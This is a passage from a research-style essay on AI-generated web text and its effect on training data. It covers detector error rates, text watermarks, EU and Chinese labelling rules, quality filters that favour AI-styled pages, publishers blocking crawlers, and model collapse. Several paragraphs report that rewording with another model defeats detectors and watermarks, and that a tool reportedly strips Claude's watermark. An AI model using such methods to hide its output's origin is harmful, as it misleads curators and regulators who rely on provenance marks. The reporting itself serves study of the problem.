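where *I* is a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Unless they are identical, the distance approaches 1 as *n* increases, and detection becomes nearly perfect. The amount of text needed grows at least in proportion to 1/TV². For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives about 230 texts, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. Halving the TV makes that number four times as large.

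DeGenTWeb shows this argument working in practice, with far fewer errors from 15 pages than from one. But most of the improvement came from the first five pages, and the error rates had levelled off by the fifteenth. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula assumes that texts are independent, whereas pages on the same site share topics and templates. A detector that mistakes one page of the Bible for AI text will probably make the same mistake on other pages. The theorem also describes the best possible detector, which would have to know exactly how likely people and AI are to write any given text. More pages won't help if human and AI text no longer differ in what the detector measures, which happened to Binoculars on the new Wix sites.

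So far, the evidence from the web favours Chakraborty and colleagues. The commercial detector scored perfectly on the same Wix posts, so they still differed clearly from the older human pages, even though Binoculars had stopped detecting the difference. It is unclear whether the difference will last, and the answer may not be the same for text in a chatbot's default style as for text that someone has tried to disguise.

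AI-written text is fairly easy to disguise. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, rewording it with a second model cut the AUROC of the detector DetectGPT from 96.5% to 59.8%. Most filler publishers have little reason to hide AI text from curators, because they earn money from visitors and gain nothing when a page enters a training corpus.

### What stays in the corpus

Suppose that a curator runs Binoculars on 1,000 pages, of which 24%, the estimated share for August 2026, are AI-written. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 27%, the detector removes about 8 of the 760 human pages and 175 of the 240 AI pages. That leaves 752 human pages and 65 AI pages, so

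65 ÷ (752 + 65) ≈ 8%

of the retained pages are still AI-written. These error rates are only illustrative. They come from a benchmark of mostly older models, and the 24% includes pages that AI merely edited. Other plausible rates give quite different results:

| False positives | False negatives | Human pages lost, of 760 | AI pages left, of 240 | AI share of retained pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
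| 1% | 27% | 8 | 65 | 7.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 38 | 48 | 6.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 8 | 240 | 24.2% |
| 0.01% | 13% | fewer than 1 | 31 | 3.9% |

The second row is for Binoculars with a looser threshold. In the third, every AI page comes from a model that the detector cannot recognise, so the filter achieves nothing. The last row is a rough estimate for Pangram's commercial detector, based on the two flags on 20,100 old pages and a miss rate of about 13% on RAID, which is derived from figures that Visokay and colleagues report.

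False negatives determine most of the result. False positives matter less to a curator than to an accused student, since a pipeline that already discards most of what it collects can spare another 30 pages in a thousand. But the open Pangram model makes many more false positives on pages that mix English with another language, so a curator who relied on it would lose a far larger share of the human writing there than on English-only pages.

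### How a watermark works

Detectors have to infer where a text came from, but a developer can also mark text by building in a pattern, called a watermark, as the model writes. Sadasivan and colleagues describe an early design in which a secret key and the previous token determine a "green list" of tokens, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same share, 14 or more, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

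Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark that does not favour any words overall. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among likely next words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they match the calculated numbers. The method is based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

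A watermark works only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word is right. Factual passages and code leave fewer choices, so they carry less of a mark. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, there may be too few changes to detect the mark. A translation by Claude is fully marked even if a person wrote the original, so a curator who discarded marked pages would lose human work that Claude had translated.

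Rewording also weakens watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a detector for the green-list watermark at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 99.8% of marked text before rewording. After another model reworded the text once, the detector caught 80.7% or 54.6%, depending on which model reworded it, and after five rounds it caught less than 20%.

### Labelling duties in the EU, China and California

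The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Breaches can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories.

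Visible labelling is a separate and much narrower duty. Publishers must label deepfakes, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that they must label text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it. An article on roof leaks would probably not need a label.

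China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible notice on generated text and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A crawler could read the notice if the publisher left it in place, but someone who pastes the text into a web page can delete the notice, and the metadata isn't copied with the text.

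California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as the EU rules. As passed in 2024, it covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does little to help curators recognise AI-written web pages.

### Reading the marks from a crawl

A watermark in the choice of words survives copying, so it should still be there when a crawler saves the page. But Common Crawl can't read it without the developer's key. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector but for now limits it to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own use of Claude. A draft of the EU code went further, PYMNTS reported, and required a free detector for "users and other interested parties", which might include curators.

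Even with access, a curator would have to run every page through each developer's detector, since Anthropic's key can't identify text from other companies' models. A developer can more easily use its key to keep its own models' output out of its next corpus. Short pages would remain a problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, below which watermarking can harm quality. About a fifth of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted in the latest crawl have fewer than 150 words.

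A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because the text may come from a model that did not yet have a watermark, or someone may have reworded it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users control how these models pick each word, so they can leave out a watermark that works at that step. The first draft of the EU code suggested building marks into the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Those marks would be harder to switch off, but copies that people have already downloaded would not have them.

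The value of watermarks to a curator therefore depends on how much AI text comes from marked models. In the same 1,000 pages, if marked models wrote half of the 240 AI pages, a watermark detector that catches 95% of marked pages and never flags a human one would leave 126 AI pages, or 14% of what remains. Matching the 8% that Binoculars reached in the first example would require marked models to have written more than three-quarters of the AI pages. The marked share could also fall if search engines began to demote marked pages, because filler publishers would then have a reason to switch to an unmarked model.

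## How quality filters and search rankings treat AI-written text

Curators who never run an AI-text detector still discard most pages, and their filtering rules may treat human and AI-written text differently. If a quality filter scores polished filler above a person's careful but untidy page, the worse page is more likely to enter the corpus. That would be adverse selection without a price, since the filter could favor worse pages even if every writer kept publishing.

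### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Hugging Face filtered FineWeb to create its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, using a small classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of web pages. Llama awarded points one at a time, and its instructions focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep it from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

To predict these ratings, the classifier uses an existing model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represent its content, and a new final layer converts those numbers into a score. The team trained this layer on 450,000 of Llama's ratings and tested the classifier on 45,000 pages not used in training. A page needs a score of at least 3 to stay in the dataset, and at that threshold the classifier's F1 score was 82%. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that qualify with the share of qualifying pages that are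 selected.) Llama's ratings also served as the correct answers in this test, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama rather than with teachers or readers.

Scoring the whole dataset took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and the filter left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but worsened them on two tests of common sense, so 3 was a compromise. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu for recent text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on its pages from crawls between 2021 and 2025, by which time AI text was spreading quickly.

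### AI-written text as the model of quality

The classifier for DCLM, another open dataset, learns from examples of good and bad text instead of ratings. It uses fastText, a simple and fast method that judges a page by its words and short phrases. According to Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, the good examples were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that a language model generated the instruction data. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page that reads like a chatbot's answer is therefore more likely to score well, whatever it contains.

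IBM relied even more on AI text for one of the classifiers behind its GneissWeb dataset. The language model Mixtral wrote 190,000 of the classifier's 200,000 examples of good text, in the form of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger version of Mixtral had rated highly, and all 200,000 examples of bad text were web pages. But IBM filters much less strictly. It combines this classifier with several other tests and keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

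A classifier trained on good and bad examples does not simply pick the pages most like the good ones. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

*p*_good(*x*) ÷ (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_good is the probability of the page among the good examples and *p*_web its probability among ordinary web pages. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't typical of the good examples. To see what this does in practice, the team filtered a web dataset with several sets of good examples and trained models with 350 million parameters on what was left. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With two of the sets, though, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples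 worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The gains came mainly from removing bad pages.

The formula also suggests that a filter's treatment of AI text depends on when it was trained. Suppose that a chatbot-like style makes up 10% of the good examples and 1% of the web. Judged on style alone, a page in that style scores 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91. If the style spreads to 24% of the web, a classifier retrained on new web pages would give the same page only 0.29, but the old classifier would still give it 0.91. Curators who keep an old filter may therefore overrate AI text. Retraining FineWeb-Edu's classifier on newer pages would not correct its scores in this way, because it copies ratings.

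### The same information in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style matters. They took 100,000 random FineWeb pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions:

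| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

A rise of 0.3 points would make the FineWeb-Edu filter admit about 7% of the pages it would otherwise have rejected. The filter normally keeps about 8% of the text it scores. If it keeps a similar share of pages, rewriting could nearly double the number that get through. In a further test on 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

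Part of the problem is the ratings that such classifiers learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students for each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The sample came from documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

A rewritten page may deserve its higher score, because a model may learn more from a clear page than from a cluttered one with the same facts. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to improve pages that filters had discarded. Mixing the new versions with web text in equal amounts gave better models overall. The Wikipedia experiment also used only AI to rewrite pages. Without pages that people had rewritten in the same style, it cannot separate the effect of the Wikipedia format from that of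 AI prose.

AI text based on Wikipedia can score higher than Wikipedia itself. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that AI models generated mostly from Wikipedia articles. Propella-1, a model that rates documents, rated SYNTH higher for educational value than the other open datasets in the comparison, including one of Wikipedia articles. But SYNTH was carefully designed, and AI-written filler might score much lower.

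### Human and AI comments in the same filters

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI text more directly. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots, and had language models comment on the same videos. They then joined short comments into longer documents and ran everything through filters modelled on those of IBM and Nvidia. The filters removed near-copies, the least readable text, text with unusual characters, and text that was unusually easy or hard for a small language model to predict.

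The filters kept human comments most often, along with AI comments from several models that were each told to write about a particular aspect of the video. They removed more of the comments from a single model without such instructions. Those comments scored 0.55 on a measure of repeated wording, compared with 0.07 for the human ones. A publisher who generates thousands of articles with the same model and prompt may therefore lose some of them to these filters, even if each article is polished.

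The NemoCurator Nemotron classifier gave human and AI comments similar educational scores, but it scored Wikipedia-style rewrites 0.41 points higher than the originals. AI authorship alone does not seem to raise its scores, so a filler article written like an encyclopedia entry may have an advantage over a chatty AI comment.

A second Nvidia classifier sorted the documents into low, medium and high quality. It rated most AI comments medium, while the human ones were more spread out. A filter that removes only the lowest tier would therefore probably favour the AI comments, and one that keeps only the highest would probably favour the human ones. But comments differ from articles, and the documents were not fully comparable because, when joining short comments, Tripto and colleagues aimed for 200 words in most groups but only 40 in those where the models had assigned topics.

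### What polish is worth now

Polish lost much of its value as a signal of quality, in Spence's sense, once chatbots could supply it for almost nothing. A filter that rewards polish can therefore score pages exactly as it did before and still select worse ones.

Suppose a filter passes 80 of 1,000 human pages. Then 300 filler pages arrive and 15% of them pass, the usual 8% plus 7% that pass only because they were rewritten. Filler is now 23% of the pool but 36% of the pages that pass (45 of 125). A fixed threshold, like FineWeb-Edu's, still keeps all 80 human pages. But a curator who has room for only 80 pages and picks at random from the 125 would keep about 51 human pages and lose the other 29, even though nobody had stopped writing.

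The 15% is a guess, because no published study has measured the share of ordinary AI-written text before and after a production filter. The studies of AI text in Common Crawl cover pages before such filtering, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* covers datasets after it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes closest. It tests three open pipelines, but on machine-made decoy pages meant to trap or mislead AI crawlers, not on ordinary AI-written text. Hugging Face's comparison of models trained on different crawls measures the effect of the text, not how much of it passed the filters.

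Checking for AI-written text in 10,000 pages from before a filter and 10,000 from after it would cost about $1,400 at the price He and Govindan paid for Pangram's commercial detector, about 7 cents a page. Anyone could run this test on FineWeb-Edu's public classifier, but only the large AI companies could run it on their own filters.

### Rankings on Bing and Google

Common Crawl gives priority to well-linked addresses rather than those that rank highly on Google, so search rankings do not decide what enters a training corpus. Rankings matter to the lemons argument mainly because they determine which writers get visitors, and therefore income.

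He and Govindan found that AI-dominated sites do well on Bing. They ran 10,000 how-to searches, and 43.8% returned at least one such site in the top ten results. The median position of AI-dominated sites was 12, compared with 11 for other sites, so Bing ranked them only slightly lower. But the comparison covers only the top 20 results, so it would miss any site that Bing had pushed further down.

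Some of these sites use old web addresses. About two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in the search results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of those had earlier been nearly empty or had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% of the other sites. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. In Akerlof's account, brand names protect buyers because the owner has a reputation to lose, but the new owner of an old address may be using up a reputation that someone else built.

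Google may be more selective. Graphite classifies roughly half of new articles as AI-generated, but its *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* classified only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search that way. However, search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so AI articles would be less common there even if Google ignored authorship. Axios reports that the AI-generated articles in the search results tended to rank below the human-written ones.

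### When AI pages fill the top ten

AI search tools add a step called retrieval. When someone asks a question, the tool looks up web pages and gives their text to a language model, which writes an answer. The pages do not change the model's weights, so a bad page can spoil one answer without affecting later ones. The effects of a bad page in a training corpus are much harder to remove because they are spread through the weights.

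Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as AI pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions and ten pages from Google for each. A small, cheap model, GPT-5-nano, then combined randomly chosen originals into 20 new articles per question, with instructions to write like a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords. The team added these one at a time and ranked the pages in two ways, with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and with a language model:

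| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the last row, an AI page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, and an original had about 20%. In earlier research that He and Govindan cite, rankers based on neural networks favoured AI text but word-matching ones did not. BM25, a word-matching ranker, probably favoured it here because of the added keywords.

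Another model judged 66.8% of the AI pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so by accuracy the AI pages were not lemons. This explains why the answers did not get worse. Yu and colleagues also tested AI pages with deliberate errors, of which only 38.4% were correct. When these made up 67% of all pages, they filled 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and less than 0.1% with the language model. Both rankers thus favoured the accurate AI pages and ranked the inaccurate ones low, which is the opposite of adverse selection. But GPT-5-nano wrote the inaccurate pages without seeing the originals, so they may have ranked low because they matched the questions less closely.

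The accuracy of the AI versions does little to help the writers of the original pages. Those pages took only two of the top ten places, although the AI articles drew their information from them. The simulation keeps all ten originals available throughout, so it cannot show how accuracy would change if their writers stopped writing.

### One source in six

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked which pages real AI search tools cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four tools and ran Pangram on the 19,154 cited sources whose text they could collect. About 16%, or one in six, were AI-generated. The share varied widely between tools:

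| Tool | AI-generated share of cited sources |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed AI-written cited sources at the same rate and flagged no human-written ones, the overall share would be about 23%. This estimate also assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which nobody confirmed.

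Nearly all the AI-generated sources came from sites that the tools rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. This suggests that a site's reputation still offers some protection against AI-generated text. But the study can't show whether the tools prefer AI text, because it did not measure how much of the text available to them was AI-written.

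A simulation by Graphite suggests that AI search tools might favor AI-written text. The company had a model answer questions using web pages, turned the answers into articles and offered these as sources in the next round. The model cited its own articles more often than the original sources, even after Graphite controlled for quality. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cautions that Graphite has a commercial interest in AI search and that the simulation does not show that real tools already behave this way.

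## Whether human writers withdraw or close their sites

Search engines and quality filters can only choose among pages that people still write and crawlers can still reach. Writers like the roofing contractor can reduce that supply by no longer writing, which leaves less human text in the world, or by blocking crawlers, which keeps their advice from curators but not from homeowners.

A decline in human writing supports the lemons argument only if AI-generated filler caused it, rather than chatbots answering readers' questions.

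### Questions that people stopped asking in public

Stack Overflow is the most familiar example of people writing less. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity there fell 25% after ChatGPT appeared. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), which cites that estimate, found no similar drop on Reddit. It compared communities where people ask for information with others that AI cannot easily replace, and ruled out a fall in posting of more than 3.4%.

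The Reddit study also repeated its analysis as though ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates. Any effect at those dates must come from trends already under way, yet the analysis found effects as large as those other studies attribute to ChatGPT. The 25% estimate for Stack Overflow may therefore include a decline that had started earlier, but these tests used Reddit communities, so they can't show how much of the 25% that would explain.

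Human-written posts could also have declined without changing the total, if machine-written posts had replaced them. The study checked for this by running the detector Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts, but the detector could not reliably tell machine-written comments from human ones. That leaves a gap for curators, because the answers on a help forum are mostly in the comments.

On Stack Overflow, basic questions lost the most ground. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sampled 30 questions a day over five years and had an AI model sort them by difficulty. The last row follows from the other two:

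| Difficulty | Average share before generative AI | Share 156 weeks after its release |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | 13.2% | 58.2% |

The share of advanced questions is about 4.4 times what it was, as we would expect if people take their simple questions to a chatbot. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, the best goods leave first. But people would still have posted fewer advanced questions than before if the total number of questions fell by more than 77%.

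### Artists and novelists

Image sites provide better evidence that people leave. Some artists left the stock image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, even as the variety of images on sale grew, and illustrators on Pixiv posted less. Both sites label AI images, so these artists lost out to images that buyers could tell were AI-generated. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an earlier study of anime images, found that AI mainly affected low-end orders and did not replace established artists. This is again the opposite of Akerlof's model, in which the best sellers leave first.

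Books are a better test because Amazon's customers often can't see whether AI wrote what they are buying. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Yet authors who were active before language models spread kept up their output of books without AI text. They also released more books in total, so some of the AI text comes from them.

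The share of books without AI text can fall even if their number doesn't. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts monthly e-book releases on Amazon at about 120,000 in late 2022 and 300,000 in late 2025. If 60% of the later books contained AI text, the share without it would have fallen from nearly 100% to 40%, but there would still be about 120,000 such books a month.

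Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text were earning less per title in most genres. If so, many authors have taken a pay cut without withdrawing. Their reservation value may be low, since people write novels for reasons besides money. A novel can also take years to write, so some authors may have quit without affecting releases yet. The stable output of established authors also doesn't show whether other people were deterred from starting to write.

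Books containing AI text get fewer readers than other books. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of the gap to which authors use AI rather than to the AI itself. People who would have written unpopular books anyway can now release more of them.

### News sites with fewer visitors

News publishers have more to lose than most novelists, because they pay staff to write. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) followed 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*. They combined estimates of daily visits with archived pages from the sites and job advertisements.

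The paper's first version, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, reported that visits fell by 13.2% after August 2024. Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results that May and changed its ranking system in August, so the decline has at least two possible causes. The revised version still describes a decline but bases its main estimates on the months before May 2024. During those months, direct visits fell moderately and visits from search held steady, but afterwards both declined. This is consistent with readers getting their answers from the summaries without clicking, although filler that outranked news articles could also have reduced search visits.

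The effect on output is less clear. Zhao and Berman counted the parts of each page that its code marks as article text, and these fell by 31.2% relative to the 100 largest retail sites. The result is not quite statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes, and a redesign can lower the count even if journalists write as much as before. The number of new article URLs also fell moderately. Buttons, forms and other interactive elements increased by 68%, and advertising technology by 50%. Publishers seem to have tried to earn more from each visit without publishing more text.

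The publishers were not replacing their writers either. They advertised fewer editorial jobs, but those advertisements declined more slowly than the ones for their other jobs. None of this suggests that these publishers are withdrawing. But they are some of the best-known names in news, and a strong reputation protects a seller from having its goods mistaken for lemons. Smaller sites may be doing worse. In He and Govindan's count, the typical site with mostly human writing added fewer new pages after ChatGPT's release, though AI may not be the cause.

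So far, the evidence on human output gives little support to the lemons argument. Artists left sites where buyers could see which images came from AI, and programmers probably had a chatbot to ask. On Amazon, where AI authorship is often hidden, established authors kept writing.

### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Many publishers who still write have closed their sites to AI companies. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses the accuracy of news sources. They read each site's robots.txt file and looked for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. They also visited each site under those crawlers' names to see whether it would refuse to send the page:

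| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, sites that shut out at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| AI crawlers named per file, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Sites that refused two Anthropic crawlers outright | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites has grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. By May 2025 nearly 60% did, while the figure for misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Popularity may explain some of the gap, since the reputable sites are more popular on average and popular sites are more likely to have staff who manage crawler rules.

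Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. If the figures are 45% and 5% of the sites with a robots.txt file, and CCBot obeys those files, it could still copy about 1,870 of the 3,299 reputable sites and about 650 of the 672 misinformation sites. The share of misinformation sites would rise from 17% of all the sites to 26% of those CCBot could copy, even if no one created new misinformation sites.

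The real effect on a training corpus is probably smaller, because news is only part of the web and a curator can blocklist known misinformation sites. But filtering can't bring back the 1,430 reputable sites, and older crawls hold only their past articles.

### The closest match to good sellers leaving

Writers withdrawing their text or closing their sites to scrapers is the change in the supply of web text that most resembles owners of good cars keeping them off the market. Careful reporting is expensive, and a newspaper can earn money from it through subscriptions, advertising or a paid licence, so it has a reason to refuse a scraper that pays nothing. A misinformation site may welcome free copying because it wants its claims to spread as widely as possible. When the price is zero for both, the better text is more likely to be withdrawn.

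In Akerlof's market, good sellers leave because lemons lower the price, but scrapers paid publishers nothing, so there was no price to lower. Publishers began refusing scrapers in 2023, when AI-written pages were still a small part of the crawl. They were reacting to AI companies' crawlers and very little to filler. Curators also know exactly which newspapers have refused, so quality isn't hidden. That makes the case more like Gresham's law, in which people can tell good money from bad.

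The comparison also covers only news. Misinformation is not the same as filler, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not measure how often filler sites block crawlers. The owner of the two hundred articles on leaks has little to protect, however, and probably would not block them.

### How common blocking is, and Cloudflare's new settings

Outside news, most sites remain open to AI crawlers. Roughly 75% of Zhao and Berman's 30 large news sites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 60% of the 500 largest. Among the largest retailers, fewer than 10% block AI crawlers. The contractor's page on leaks is therefore much more likely to stay available than a newspaper investigation.

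More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, so its figures give a broader view. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. That is about 3.5% of all domains, not counting sites that refuse crawlers by other means.

Cloudflare planned to raise that number by changing its default settings. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker (2026) announced in July that from 15 September new sites would by default block training crawlers on pages with advertisements, while search crawlers would still be allowed. But Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and under the plan any customer who blocked training would have blocked those crawlers too. The customer's site could then have disappeared from Google's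 search results.

The change took effect on that date in a milder form. In August, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) had already described a default under which sites funded by advertising "disallow" training, which is weaker than blocking it. Cloudflare stops crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets in the three mixed crawlers, which Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls "Accountable", for search and adds a request to robots.txt not to train on the pages. Owners who choose the full block instead now lose all three, along with the search traffic they bring.

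When publishers decide for themselves whether to block crawlers, the ones with valuable text opt out and the rest stay, which makes the remaining pool worse. A default block on every new site with advertisements also covers filler, much of which exists to carry ads. Crawlers would lose more pages, but good pages would make up a smaller share of the loss.

### Crawlers that come anyway

A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues review one study that found that the major AI crawlers generally obey, and another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some bots use another crawler's name. In the researchers' own tests, the sites that refused to send pages identified crawlers only by the names they gave, so a crawler with a false name could have got through.

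Cloudflare tries to identify crawlers that ignore a site's rules and block them. It can't block the three mixed crawlers this way, because they also need the pages for search. Once Google has copied an article, the publisher depends on Google not to train on it. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour requests not to train on a site's pages. Microsoft's crawler doesn't support the new rule yet, but the company aims to add support in early 2027.

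When reputable news sites block crawlers through robots.txt, only the curators who respect the file lose those sites from their pools. Open datasets that rely on Common Crawl are among the most exposed, because its crawler follows robots.txt and Common Crawl's users can't replace the missing sites with a licence.

### What blocking costs a publisher

The owner of a good car who refuses a low offer still has the car, but a publisher that blocks a crawler may lose readers. Publishers began blocking in different weeks, so Zhao and Berman estimated this loss by comparing, for each week, traffic to sites that were already blocking with traffic to sites that began later or never did. Traffic to the two groups had followed similar trends in the 12 weeks beforehand, and 19 of the 24 sites that blocked changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around that time.

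Over the first six weeks, weekly visits fell by about 7%:

| Source of the traffic figures | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The first version of the paper estimated a much larger loss, 23% of all visits and 14% of visits by people. The new estimate is also less certain. Comscore's figures matter most because they come from a household panel, which excludes bots, but the interval includes zero. A second statistical method gives a fall of only about 2% in the Comscore data. With a longer window, the estimates stay negative but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Sites ranked 101st to 500th show no sign of a loss.

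Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks them, so fewer people are reminded to visit it. That effect would have to be quick to explain a fall in visits within six weeks. Blocking training crawlers can't remove anything from a model that has already learned from the site. Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages to answer a question could take effect that fast, but chatbots sent publishers few visitors in 2023.

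Some publishers let AI crawlers back in during 2024. Others may accept a short-term loss because a closed site strengthens their position in licence negotiations. If the loss is real, it limits how many large publishers will withdraw and gives smaller ones less reason to reconsider withdrawing.

Cloudflare's milder setting protects a site's place in search results, but none of the 24 publishers had changed its rules for the main search crawlers, so the 7% loss didn't come from refusing those crawlers. A publisher might avoid that loss by refusing only training crawlers and admitting those that fetch pages for a chatbot's users. Zhao and Berman's estimate can't show whether this would work, because it measures from the date a site first refuses any AI crawler, whatever its purpose.

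## What AI-written text does to the models trained on it

When publishers close their sites to crawlers, AI-written pages make up a larger share of what a curator can still collect. How much this matters depends on how those pages affect the next model. The best-known concern is model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety over generations of models, which can happen even if each model copies its training data almost perfectly.

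### Why copies of copies lose variety

Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and use them to estimate its centre and its variance, which measures how spread out it is. Then draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, estimate again, and keep going. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so a plain estimate of the variance tends to come out slightly too small. Each round multiplies its expected value by

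1 − 1/*n*

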